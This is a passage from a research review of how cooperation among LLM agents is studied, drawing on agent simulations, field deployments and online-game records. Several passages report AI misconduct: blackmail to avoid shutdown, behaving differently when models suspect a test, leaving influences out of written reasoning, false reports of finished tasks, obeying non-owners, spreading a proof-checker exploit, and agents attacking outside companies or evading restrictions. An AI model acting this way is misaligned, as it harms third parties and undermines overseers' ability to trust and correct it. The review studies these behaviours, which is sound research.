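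Economists can compare imaginary and real payments in experiments with people. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. Most often, payment did not change average performance, though it usually reduced the variation. It helped in tasks where extra effort improves results, and it made people less generous and less willing to take risks. Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) had people choose between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. Multiplying the real payoffs by 20 or more made people choose the safer lottery much more often, but multiplying hypothetical payoffs in the same way hardly changed their choices.

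Researchers testing a language model have no paid condition for comparison, so they can only change the number in the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) scaled the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation was sensitive to their size. The patience threshold doesn't explain this, because multiplying the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 100 leaves it at (500 − 300)/(500 − 100), or one half. People have a reason to be more careful with larger sums because they can lose something, whereas a model may only associate large sums with different kinds of text.

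### Energy and survival

Consequences inside a simulation are easier to vary. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made five agents pay for every token (a word or part of a word) that they generated. The agents ran on small open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. On each of 30 simulated days, they first recommended actions to one another. Each agent then privately chose to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. The jobs were exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. Each call to a model cost

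0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens generated and S is the size of the model. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore cost 60 units for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9. An agent with no energy left stopped acting until somebody donated some. Hunger would be an invented need for an agent, but this cost depends on what the model actually does, and a company that deploys an agent also pays for its tokens.

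Hansen and colleagues ran the simulation with two objectives. They prompted each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative condition. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Agent's model (size) | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
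| Nemotron 3 Nano (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen 3 (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive condition. In the cooperative condition, almost all donations went to the two largest models, which had run out of energy, and the most generous agent also ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Hansen and colleagues describe this as cooperation that can become self-sacrifice.

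It was also a poor way to follow the instruction. The two largest models earned 0.45 and 0.36 units from jobs for every unit they spent, so the group usually lost energy by reviving them. The days in the table add up to 109 for the five competitive agents and 112 for the cooperative ones, out of a possible 150. The donations mostly moved activity from efficient agents to inefficient ones. Measuring cooperation by counting donations would miss this, much as survival rates in GovSim can fail to show that the agents barely use the lake.

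When Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty, no agent ran out of energy and no agent donated under either objective. Donations therefore seem to depend on the threat of deactivation as well as on the shared goal. But removing the penalty also halved the energy charged per token for the smaller models and cut it by more for the larger ones, so the variant does not separate the effect of equal rates from the effect of low rates. Charging every agent the same higher rate would separate them.

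In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times, all under competition. This is weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that sabotaged a job used up its action and gave up the chance to earn that day. Bad advice was a cheaper way to gain at others' expense. Competitive agents more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to share the reward, and some asked for donations.

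The prompt told the agents that survival was their primary motivation, so the experiment cannot show whether deactivation would affect a model without that instruction. Hansen and colleagues also acknowledge that five runs per condition leave large variation, and they expect different wording or models to change the results.

### When a model takes the scenario for a test

An agent told that energy is scarce may act as if the scarcity were real, or as if it were being tested on how it handles scarcity. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, measured how much this can matter in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed 16 models in invented companies. In one scenario, a model that manages a company's email reads that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs in one version of the test. When the researchers told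 the model to consider first whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was a test.

The model may behave better when it believes it is being observed, which is the obvious interpretation, but the belief it states may also have no effect on its behaviour. Suppose a model blackmails in 40 of 100 runs for reasons unrelated to whether it thinks it is being tested. It says the situation is real in 37 of those 40 runs and in 30 of the other 60. It then blackmails in 55% of the runs where it says the situation is real and 9% of the runs where it says it is a test. This is almost the pattern that Anthropic found, although the belief has no effect on anything. A leaning towards or away from blackmail could produce the statement, even if the model writes the statement first.

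Models also leave influences out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another group at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A transcript with no mention of a test therefore does not show that the model believed the situation was real. Asking the model directly has the further drawback of raising a suspicion it might not otherwise have expressed.

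Changing a model's apparent belief that it is being tested, then observing its behaviour, gives better evidence than the model's own statements. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by editing passages about being tested in a model's reasoning and having it continue from there. Models acted covertly less often when the reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation than when it did not. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests, without relying on what the model wrote, and misaligned behaviour became more frequent in some cases. Such interventions can disturb other parts of a model's processing, so they do not isolate belief perfectly, but they do rule out the explanation that a model's statement about being tested is only an excuse.

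Models can also tell many tests from real use. Needham and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random real interaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline. Both did better on agent transcripts than on ordinary chats, which is relevant here because most simulated societies consist of agents.

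These studies mostly measure misconduct, so the size and direction of the effect on cooperation remain uncertain. An agent that suspects a test might take either fewer fish from the lake or more. A researcher could run the same lake scenario in several versions, from an obvious exercise to a convincing set of work logs, and measure both the catch and how easily other models identify each version as a test. If the catch differed greatly between versions, she couldn't use the obvious one to predict behaviour at work.

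### Agents with real email accounts

Another way to avoid an artificial setting is to give agents real tools and observe them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) did this for two weeks in January and February 2026. They used six agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. All six ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory, tools and a schedule. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, with encouragement from the organisers to break things.

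The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to one another. One agent had to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client without checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of its machine contradicted the report. Some attacks failed, including attempts to get an agent to forge an email or tamper with data.

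In GovSim, the code carries out every catch, so an agent can't mistakenly report a catch it never made. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could mistakenly report actions they hadn't carried out. They also had to work out whose instructions counted, whereas a sandbox usually identifies every participant correctly. An agent that shares a server pool and obeys anyone who writes to it would be cooperative in one sense, but a rival could use this to take server capacity from the agent's owner.

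This design ruled out estimating failure rates or comparing the models. Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete case is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. It doesn't show how often an agent would fail with ordinary users, who are less determined than twenty researchers looking for faults. The two models also worked on separate chat servers alongside different agents, so nobody can attribute a difference between them to the model.

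The agents were less autonomous than their setup was meant to make them. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention, but scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most actions. Even after installing a corrected version, the researchers saw no agent organise longer work for itself without explicit instructions. The findings therefore apply more to pairs of people and agents than to a society of agents.

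### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and seemed to be inventing a private language. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society of more than two million registered agents with no human participants.

The forum's design did not guarantee this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the database unprotected. About 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the platform claimed at the time, an average of 88 each. Journalists at 404 Media found that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

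Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. Most agents on the forum ran on OpenClaw, which woke them every four hours or more to read and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting should make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but give 1.16.

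Li calculated this for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, drawn from 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Li treats values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. By that standard, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous account.

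An outage of about 44 hours after the security breach provided a partial check, because every agent then needed its operator to log it in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (The 36.9% must be based on a different group of accounts from the 54.8%.) This fits Li's interpretation, but it mainly shows that accounts with irregular timing had attentive operators, who may not have written the posts.

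Regular timing also does not reliably indicate autonomy. A person can schedule promotional posts every four hours, and an agent that posts only when it finds something relevant will post irregularly without human involvement. Signs of promotion or assigned tasks in the text were not associated with irregular timing. Li concludes that the two measures capture different kinds of human influence, but one of them could instead capture little influence at all. The 15.3% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of accounts that ran on a steady schedule.

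Moltbook exposed agents to outside influences that sandbox towns lack. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), its agents also worked as personal assistants and coding tools, so they came with histories and instructions that no researcher had written. The platform also had cryptocurrency speculation, and 2.6% of its content contained prompt injections, text meant to make other agents follow hidden commands. An agent might therefore engage with a post because its owner had a financial interest in a cryptocurrency's price.

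All this makes the forum a poor place to learn how agents cooperate. In Li's data, four accounts produced 32% of all comments, and 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. Agents rarely responded to those who had commented on their posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that such patterns may be a thin imitation of human social media, or that agents may have social behaviour that looks different from people's. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports no check that the accounts were non-human. It also lacks a comparison with a human forum, which it names as its most important gap. Without that comparison, even a confirmed habit of Moltbook's agents could be a general habit of online discussion.

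### Personal agents in a Californian village

In June 2026, the event organiser Edge City gave agents to people whose identities and interests were known. Its month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, brought together hundreds of people for talks, meals and projects. The announcement, Edge Esmeralda (2026), argued that agents in simulations have no ties to particular people, whereas the owners of these agents would know one another, share meals and have to live with the results for weeks.

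Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* gives the organisers' account of a village with 239 agents, which could search its calendar, sign people up for events and negotiate introductions with one another. From participants' profiles and wishes, the system identified 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them. In 147 cases both people agreed and began chatting. The median successful negotiation between agents lasted 4.9 seconds, while the two people took a median of 20 hours to accept. Agents in a simulated town can act as soon as they agree, but these introductions had to wait for the owners' approval.

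Agents also allocated real money. Residents created 82 artificial representatives, each with its own values and style, to judge 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, the representatives estimated how much good different amounts would do, and an algorithm combined the estimates to divide $1,000 among the proposals. The $10,000 went to purposes ranging from 3D-printing material to a study of trauma. The residents did not confirm the allocation before the system recorded it. One owner found that their representative had voted much as they would have, and another had to correct a vote. These comments are too few to show how well the 82 representatives matched their owners. Measuring that would require asking the owners to vote separately.

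The village also had a common-pool resource, a single supply of language-model credits, which the agents together used up while each served its own owner. Cosmos Institute concludes that alignment with individuals does not automatically produce alignment with the group. The situation resembles the lake, and the server pool even more. But the organisers' account omits usage figures for individual agents and does not specify whether the agents could see how much was left or discuss it. They may have overused the credits knowingly, like fishers who see the stock falling, or may have had no information about the supply. The total of 17.5 billion tokens comes to about 3.6 million for every message that participants sent, so background work and rereading of stored text probably used far more than answering people did. If so, owners may have had little idea of how much their agents were using.

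People's attention also ran short. After one talk, four or five people messaged the same participant to arrange meetings, and planning them became a burden. Each introduction may have been reasonable by itself, and no agent was burdened by the others' requests. GovSim counts only fish, so a similar overload among simulated villagers would not affect its scores.

Before the event, Edge Esmeralda's organisers predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones, and that some agents would bargain in ways their owners would not endorse. They promised pre-registered hypotheses and surveys at the start and end. Their later account gives totals instead of these comparisons and describes the month as an initial field test. There was no comparison group without agents, so some of the 147 connections might have happened anyway. Participants had also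 chosen to attend a gathering for builders and technologists, so they were probably more willing than most people to try agents and forgive their errors.

Even here, agents' identities were not always clear. Huxiu describes an exchange on the residents' agent forum in which two apparently different agents responded to a proposal from the same account. Agents there also argued over a plan to package the forum's discussions for profit, and some refused to support it. It is hard to know whether an owner had asked an agent to take either side.

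### An exploit among a hundred mathematics agents

Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics agents gave them real work and contained a flaw the researchers had not planned, though it had no outside users. According to Clark's summary in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of them unsolved. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read every accepted proof in a shared library. The system prompt forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

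After nearly an hour, the group had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to make the automatic checker accept false proofs. Within 27 minutes, the method had spread through the library, and the group had "solved" the other 34.

| Role | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

The agents that changed their minds had seen false proofs enter the library, which suggested that the threat in the prompt was empty. Accepted problems also disappeared from the list, so an honest agent could lose its work on a problem if another agent cheated. In effect, the stake in the prompt lost its force when the agents observed different consequences. This can't happen in most published games, because the code enforces the stated payoffs exactly.

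Some agents reported the fault, proposed repairs, and in one case stopped work in protest. But nobody was monitoring the feedback channel, and agents could not remove a false proof or penalise its author. The researchers therefore recommend graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes, two of Ostrom's principles that GovSim also lacks.

One of the protesting agents suggested that the exercise might be an alignment test. This makes its conduct less clear evidence of honesty, although the other agents could have reached the same conclusion without writing it down. The percentages also come from agents that shared one library and reacted to one discovery, so they describe only that group. A different discoverer, or the same discovery ten minutes later, might have produced quite different shares. Researchers could estimate how often cheating spreads by repeating the run with a planted flaw,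 but the flaw would no longer be accidental.

### Tests that reached other people's systems

Some agents have had real effects while their developers were testing or training them. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes, among other cases, a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to attack another company, the software platform Hugging Face. It concludes that safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to groups. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the attack in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Their pursuit of success in a test damaged a company that had no part in it, so researchers can't assume that an agent will show restraint because it recognises a test.

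Clark reports another case from mid-June, in which agents with a web-search task were supposed only to read the internet. They found a way to write to a little-known German wiki and left about 18,000 posts there, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions. The agents cooperated successfully, in that each could use the others' work, but this harmed the wiki's owners and the people relying on the test results. Outside researchers could reconstruct the exchange from the posts, but they had no control over the task and no comparable group without access to the wiki. They identified the writers partly from the agents' descriptions of themselves as OpenAI systems. Such descriptions would prove little on Moltbook, but OpenAI has acknowledged this incident.

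## Online games as natural experiments with people

Outside researchers had to reconstruct the wiki episode from posts, but a company that runs an online game can log everything its players do in the game. Some of these games keep thousands of people in one persistent world, where they trade, form alliances, fight and cheat one another for years. The records cover far larger groups and far longer periods than a laboratory study could.

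Castronova (2005), in *On the Research Value of Large Games*, compared large online games to the supercolliders of physics. He argued that nobody can rerun the history of a real society, and that laboratory groups are too small to substitute for a society. A game company, however, runs many copies of the same world, called servers, and each develops its own history. A researcher could build several identical worlds, change one feature in some of them and watch what happens.

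Players also have something to lose. According to The Walrus, Castronova surveyed 3,500 players of the fantasy game EverQuest, who spent over 20 hours a week in it. A fifth agreed that they lived in Norrath, the game's world, and only travelled outside it. These "residents" owned virtual goods worth about $3,000 each on average. But the players were overwhelmingly male and on average 24 years old, so they weren't representative of any society.

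### Forty copies of EverQuest

Castronova's main example is players' choice of where to trade. In 2001, sellers in EverQuest advertised in a chat channel that reached only players in the same zone, and buyer and seller had to meet to exchange goods, so everybody gained from using one marketplace. This is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma, because nobody could profit by trading somewhere else.

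Castronova asked players on 40 servers where they would go to sell an item. On 35 servers, at least 80% named the same zone, but the zone differed between servers. The market was in East Commons on 27 servers, Greater Faydark on nine and North Freeport on four. He considers East Commons arguably the most convenient site, and concludes that shared expectations were enough to keep the market elsewhere on 13 servers. The company had also filled seven new servers partly with players from older servers that all traded in East Commons, but only three of the new servers settled there.

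Each server is like one run of a simulation, so EverQuest provided 40 runs of roughly the same society. But players traded in East Commons on 14 of the 16 servers that opened by the end of March 1999, compared with 13 of the 24 that opened later. Changes to the game or differences between early and late players could explain the gap. The servers also may not have been independent, since players could learn from friends or websites where people traded on other servers. Lehdonvirta objects to the term "virtual world" because it invites incorrect assumptions about these games.

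In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control expose comparable groups to different conditions. Parallel game servers provide a natural experiment only if they differ in a condition that the players did not choose. Four EverQuest servers had special rules for combat between players. Castronova noticed weak agreement about the market on two of them (69% each) and suggested that sellers avoided gathering where others could attack them. But agreement on the other two was 89% and 93%. Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret, because people who like fighting choose servers that allow it.

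About a year after the survey, the company added a purpose-built market, the Bazaar, and trade moved there on every server. This shows that a much better site can overcome habit, but no server without a Bazaar remained for comparison. If the company had opened it on 20 random servers a few months before the others, comparing the two groups would have measured its effect.

Castronova, Bell and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned players to two copies of a small fantasy world. In one copy, a health potion cost twice as much, and players there bought 43% fewer potions. This is good evidence that players respond to prices, but the researchers had to build their own world and attracted only a few dozen players. Large commercial worlds have many more players, but the companies that run them control the rules.

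### Rules and scarce memory on Minecraft servers

In the building game Minecraft, anyone can run a server and set its rules. Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, treated these servers as small societies managing scarce resources. Some of the scarcity is physical, since guides recommend about a gigabyte of extra memory per player and a few careless or malicious users can slow the game for everyone. A Minecraft server is therefore a closer human counterpart to the companies' shared server pool than a fishing village is.

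Administrators govern by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules. One lets players lock their belongings, another limits the size of the world to save disk space, and a third keeps a public history of who changed what. Others ban players temporarily or permanently. Several of these resemble Ostrom's principles of monitoring and graduated sanctions.

Over two years, Frey and Sumner's program contacted 370,000 servers several times a day. They analysed the 5,216 that stayed online, lasted at least a month and reported their rules fully. They measured a server's success by its core group, the number of people who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. The median core group was one person, and fewer than 5% of administrators built a core group of more than four.

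Servers intended for more players had more rules. Among larger servers, those with more rules also had larger core groups, and this held when Frey and Sumner included their other measures of governance. In that combined analysis, larger servers with a wider variety of rules had smaller core groups, contrary to the theory they were testing. Larger servers also relied more on plugins that strengthen the administrator. Frey and Sumner interpret this as support for strong leadership, because players can leave a bad administrator, but they found no significant link between these plugins and success.

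The administrators chose their own rules, so this is not a natural experiment. Frey and Sumner argue that a server cannot keep a large core group without first solving its resource problems, which would make good rules a cause of success. They concede that a large core group could instead lead an administrator to add rules, or that a charismatic leader could produce both. They also excluded some 70,000 servers that closed within a month, so their data can't show whether rules help a new community survive its first weeks.

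Players can easily leave a server because their identity and friendships carry over to the next one. A fisher with a boat and a house by the lake cannot leave so easily, and so has more reason to put up with bad rules or fight to change them.

### Friends and enemies in Pardus

Pardus is a free browser game in which each player pilots a spaceship. Its makers, who include researchers, have kept daily backups since 2005 and could study every message, trade and attack. Szell, Lambiotte and Thurner (2010), in *Multirelational organization of large-scale social networks in an online world*, analysed 18,819 players over the first 445 days of one of the game's three universes. The table gives the share of links between players that went both ways.

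| Link from one player to another | Share returned |
|---|---|
| Sent a private message | 84% |
| Marked as a friend | 68% |
| Traded | 57% |
| Placed a bounty | 20% |
| Attacked | 13% |
| Marked as an enemy | 11% |

Players in this game returned friendly acts much more often than hostile ones. Part of the reason may be that strong players attack weak ones, who cannot hit back. Szell and colleagues also suggest that some players ignore an enemy to show contempt.

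*Emergence of good conduct, scaling and Zipf laws in human behavioral sequences* (Thurner, Szell and Sinatra, 2011) followed the most active players over 1,238 days. After a player received a hostile act, their next act was hostile 27% of the time, compared with 2% after a friendly one. With the order of events shuffled, the figure after a friendly act was 10%. Hostility therefore provokes hostility, but usually not immediately. The next act could be directed at anyone, so the measure captures mood or general conflict as well as retaliation.

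Thurner and colleagues report that about 90% of all acts were positive, which is the "good conduct" of their title. That figure depends on counting every message as positive, which they did, reasoning that enemies seldom write to each other. Messages made up 83% of the acts. Among the rest, hostile acts outnumbered friendly ones by about 660,000 to 496,000, mostly because of attacks. Szell and colleagues had found that players who attack each other often exchange messages, some of which may be threats.

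The records also bear on Heider's balance theory, which Zhou and colleagues used to test agents in groups of three. Two unlinked players who shared a friend were about seven times as likely to become friends as enemies. If a third player was friends with one and enemies with the other, the two were about eleven times as likely to become enemies as friends. Players almost never turned an existing friendship into enmity or the reverse. A simulation in which agents keep changing sides could end with a balanced group without resembling how these players reached balance.

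Szell and colleagues could observe players' behavior without interviewing anyone, and nothing in the game reminded players that it was recording them. Players knew they were in a game, but they had no experimenter to please.

At least one regularity also matches data from outside the game. Thurner (2018), in *Virtual social science*, reports that the more messages two players exchanged, the more contacts they shared. Pairs that exchanged eight times as many messages had nearly twice the overlap. Mobile phone records show the same pattern. This is direct evidence of behavioural fidelity for the structure of friendship, but not for theft or war, which have much milder consequences in Pardus, where money has no value outside the game.

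### Alliances and betrayal in EVE Online

Pardus alliances averaged 23 members, and each had a common cash pool. In EVE Online, another space game, alliances can have thousands of members and fight over territory for years. The game opened in 2003, and nearly all players outside China share a single universe. Its developer permits fraud, theft and spying within the game, and the outlying regions have no police. Marcus Carter's *Treacherous Play* (2022) studies EVE as one of three games that allow players to deceive and betray one another.

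The best-known betrayal came in 2009, when a director of the alliance Band of Brothers defected to its rival, Goonswarm, and used his permissions to dissolve the alliance from within. Its members had spent years building it, and no authority restored it. Alliances therefore have to limit what each officer can do and watch for spies, problems that don't arise in a simulation where five named agents share a lake. Players can also break promises in Welfare Diplomacy, but they meet for a single game and have no organization to steal from.

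Even here, there is some enforcement. The software carries out every transfer exactly, and the company can ban players who tamper with it. There is also only one universe, and so only one history of its wars to study. Players' records can show that long-lived cooperation is possible when players can gain from betrayal, but not how often alliances would survive if the same world started again.

### A plague and a deleted world

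Unexpected events can give researchers a comparison they could not have arranged. In September 2005, an update to World of Warcraft added a monster whose attack, Corrupted Blood, infected nearby players. Players' pets carried the infection out of its intended area, and it killed weaker characters in crowded cities. Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, describe how some players with healing powers rushed to help. They may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infected players alive and carrying the disease to new places. Other players deliberately spread it, according to Imperial College London's *When Games Become Laboratories*. The company tried quarantine, which failed, and then reset the servers.

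The outbreak became a standard example of what games can teach, but there is no research-grade data on it. Science News' *Virtual Worlds, Real Science* recounts that Fefferman asked the company to preserve the records, but its staff were busy fixing the error and were not logging data for her. She and Lofgren relied on observation, websites and interviews, so nobody knows what share of players helped, fled or spread the disease. Even their estimate of about 100 new infections per case per hour in the cities is based on a few known settings.

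Characters in this game also come back to life after they die. Lofgren and Fefferman accept that this encourages players to take risks, but think researchers could estimate by how much. Critics told them that nobody spreads disease for fun in real life. Lofgren answered, in an interview quoted on Wowhead, that wilfully ignoring the risk to others comes close. Lofgren and Fefferman wanted researchers to check future virtual outbreaks against historical ones before drawing practical conclusions.

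An event in the Korean game ArcheAge is far better documented. Before the game's release, the company ran a test for about eleven weeks, then deleted every character and possession. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses 275 million records of 81,174 players from the test. The unravelling argument suggests that if penalties lose their force near the end, players should stop cooperating and start attacking one another.

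As the game neared its end, players sent more mail and formed more groups, and the tone of their chat became slightly more positive. They completed far fewer quests and stopped developing their characters. They didn't rush to spend their money, although it was about to disappear.

Murder, which in ArcheAge means killing a player of one's own race, became more frequent relative to permitted fights in the last third of the test. This may be partly because permitted fights declined after the fifth week. In the last two weeks, 334 players committed at least one murder, which is 0.4% of everyone who had taken part but a larger share of those still playing. Players who quit early were more likely to kill than those who stayed, which suggests the people present at the end were unusually attached to the game.

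Players could expect to meet again after the test ended, because the company held another one before launching the game. Being pleasant in a group is also part of the fun and requires little sacrifice. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who would have to give up something valuable to keep cooperating until the last day. It also had no parallel server that kept running, so nobody can separate the effect of the deadline from players' boredom by the tenth week.

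### Game records as a standard for simulated societies

Most comparisons with human data have used short laboratory games, which cannot show how a town should behave after a month. Records from online games can, if researchers compare the right things. With EverQuest, they could compare how outcomes vary between runs. Players settled on East Commons on 27 of 40 real servers. If each run of a simulated Norrath had the same chance of settling there, ten runs would all do so only about 2% of the time. A simulation in which all ten runs settled on East Commons would probably be too uniform, perhaps because the agents share a preference for one name, as they did in SILICA's naming game.

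Researchers could compare agents with Pardus players on measures such as how often they return an attack or act with hostility after suffering it. They could also announce a closing date for a simulation and check whether agents, like ArcheAge players, stop investing in themselves before they stop helping one another. Project Sid ran its agents in Minecraft, so a researcher could give agent administrators the same catalogue of plugins that human administrators use and see whether they add rules as their towns grow.

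For these comparisons, the agents need the same opportunities as the players. A Pardus player regains 5,760 action points a day and can save at most 6,100, so a typical player logs in once a day and uses them within a few minutes. An agent that acts around the clock without such a limit would have more chances to attack, so its daily count of attacks would not be comparable to a player's. The researcher also has to match the population, because an agent with the persona of a retired teacher should not be expected to behave like a player base in which 90% of characters are male.

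Models may have read about Corrupted Blood or the markets of Norrath, so unpublished logs would make a safer test. Researchers could tune a simulation on the first year of one Pardus universe, then compare it, unchanged, with later years and with another universe. A match would support claims about how such players behave. The logs could also help a company predict what its agents will encounter when they deal with people.

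## Control, realism and environments of rising complexity

Online games such as Pardus include much of what a matrix game leaves out, but an outside researcher cannot rerun the same year with one rule changed. In a simulation with language-model agents, the researcher can choose how much of the world to include. Adding more makes it harder to tell what caused a result, and researchers disagree about how much to include.

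### The case for matrix games

A researcher can solve a matrix game before any agent plays it. In the prisoner's dilemma, she knows the best reply in a single round, the best joint outcome, and how likely another round must be for steady cooperation to be in each player's interest. She can measure how far each model's play is from these benchmarks. Nobody can calculate the equilibrium of Emergence World, so she can't use one to tell whether a theft there is good play, bad play or obedience to a role.

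Simple games are also easy to repeat. Ye and colleagues ran every version 30 times, which let them show that GPT-5.2's cooperation depended on the layout of its persona. Towns may have the same weakness, but they are too expensive to run often enough to check in the same way. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six games, with 50 simulations per model in the basic version of each. In one game, ten players share a pool of 100 tokens and can each take up to ten. The experimenter triples whatever remains and divides it equally, so a token left in the pool returns 0.3 to the player who left it and 3 to the group. The selfish choice is to take ten, but the group does best if everyone takes nothing. Play came close to the group's best outcome only 0.5% of the time in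 this game, but 64% of the time in a game where players gain by matching one another's effort. The comparison is possible because both games have a known best outcome.

Gupta and colleagues argue that virtual towns and simulations of historical diplomacy rely on layers of prompts and engineered incentives, which makes it hard to identify the mechanism that sustains cooperation.

### The case for rich environments

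In a matrix game, an agent cooperates by picking the option that the researcher has defined as cooperation. On a shared server pool, no option is defined that way, so an agent has to notice that another company's job is about to fail, work out what would help, free the capacity before the deadline, and avoid deleting anything its own employer needs. If it succeeds at each of these four steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, it helps in only 66% of cases, even though it would be scored as fully cooperative in a matrix game.

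Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, before language-model agents existed. They point out that in real dilemmas, cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and is a property of a whole policy, a rule for acting in every situation. Each player also sees only part of the world, and can see part of what the other is starting to do. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) adds that games for pairs or small groups cannot show how norms form in large societies.

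Leibo and colleagues backed the argument with two video games on a grid, which they call sequential social dilemmas. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn a larger reward if they are close together when one catches it. The players were neural networks that each learned independently by trial and error.

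The researchers then let aggressive and peaceful players meet in Gathering, and lone and joint hunters in Wolfpack, and averaged the rewards for each pairing. Under many settings of Gathering and some of Wolfpack, the averages formed a prisoner's dilemma. Giving the players larger networks increased defection in Gathering and decreased it in Wolfpack, although a theorist who saw only the payoff tables would expect similar behaviour in both games. Defecting in Gathering requires aiming at a moving rival, which is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack the harder skill is hunting together, so larger networks helped cooperation. A table of four payoffs cannot represent this difference in which skill is harder to learn, whatever values it contains.

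Leibo and colleagues accept that greater realism is not a merit by itself. If the grid games led to the same conclusions as the matrix games, Occam's razor would favour the matrix games. Their evidence that the conclusions differ has a gap, because Wolfpack also produced other kinds of payoff table under some settings, so payoffs could explain part of the contrast. Their players also started knowing nothing, whereas a language model arrives with most of its skills. For a language model, the equivalent of a behaviour that is hard to learn would be an action that it can describe but often gets wrong.

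Simple experiments can sometimes predict the complicated case from its parts, which is a better defence of them than a general appeal to simplicity. Wu and Xiao measured language-model agents' responses in isolated decisions and used them in a formula for the effect of gossip. The formula matched the effect in their full society of agents at both population sizes, excluding the known last round. The match was easy at 64 agents, however, because gossip had no effect there. Wu and Xiao also warn that realistic conversation can make results harder to explain when it hides how individual behaviour produces group behaviour.

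### Keeping models simple or keeping them descriptive

Researchers who simulated societies with hand-written rules had the same dispute. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Robert Axelrod recommended the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid". He wanted complexity to appear in a simulation's results and not in its assumptions, because a modeller who gets a surprising result needs to understand everything that went into it. Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss answered in *From KISS to KIDS* (2005) with "keep it descriptive, stupid". They saw no reason why a simple model of a complicated society should be more likely to be true. They argued that a modeller should start from the evidence, including what the people involved say, and simplify only when the evidence justifies it.

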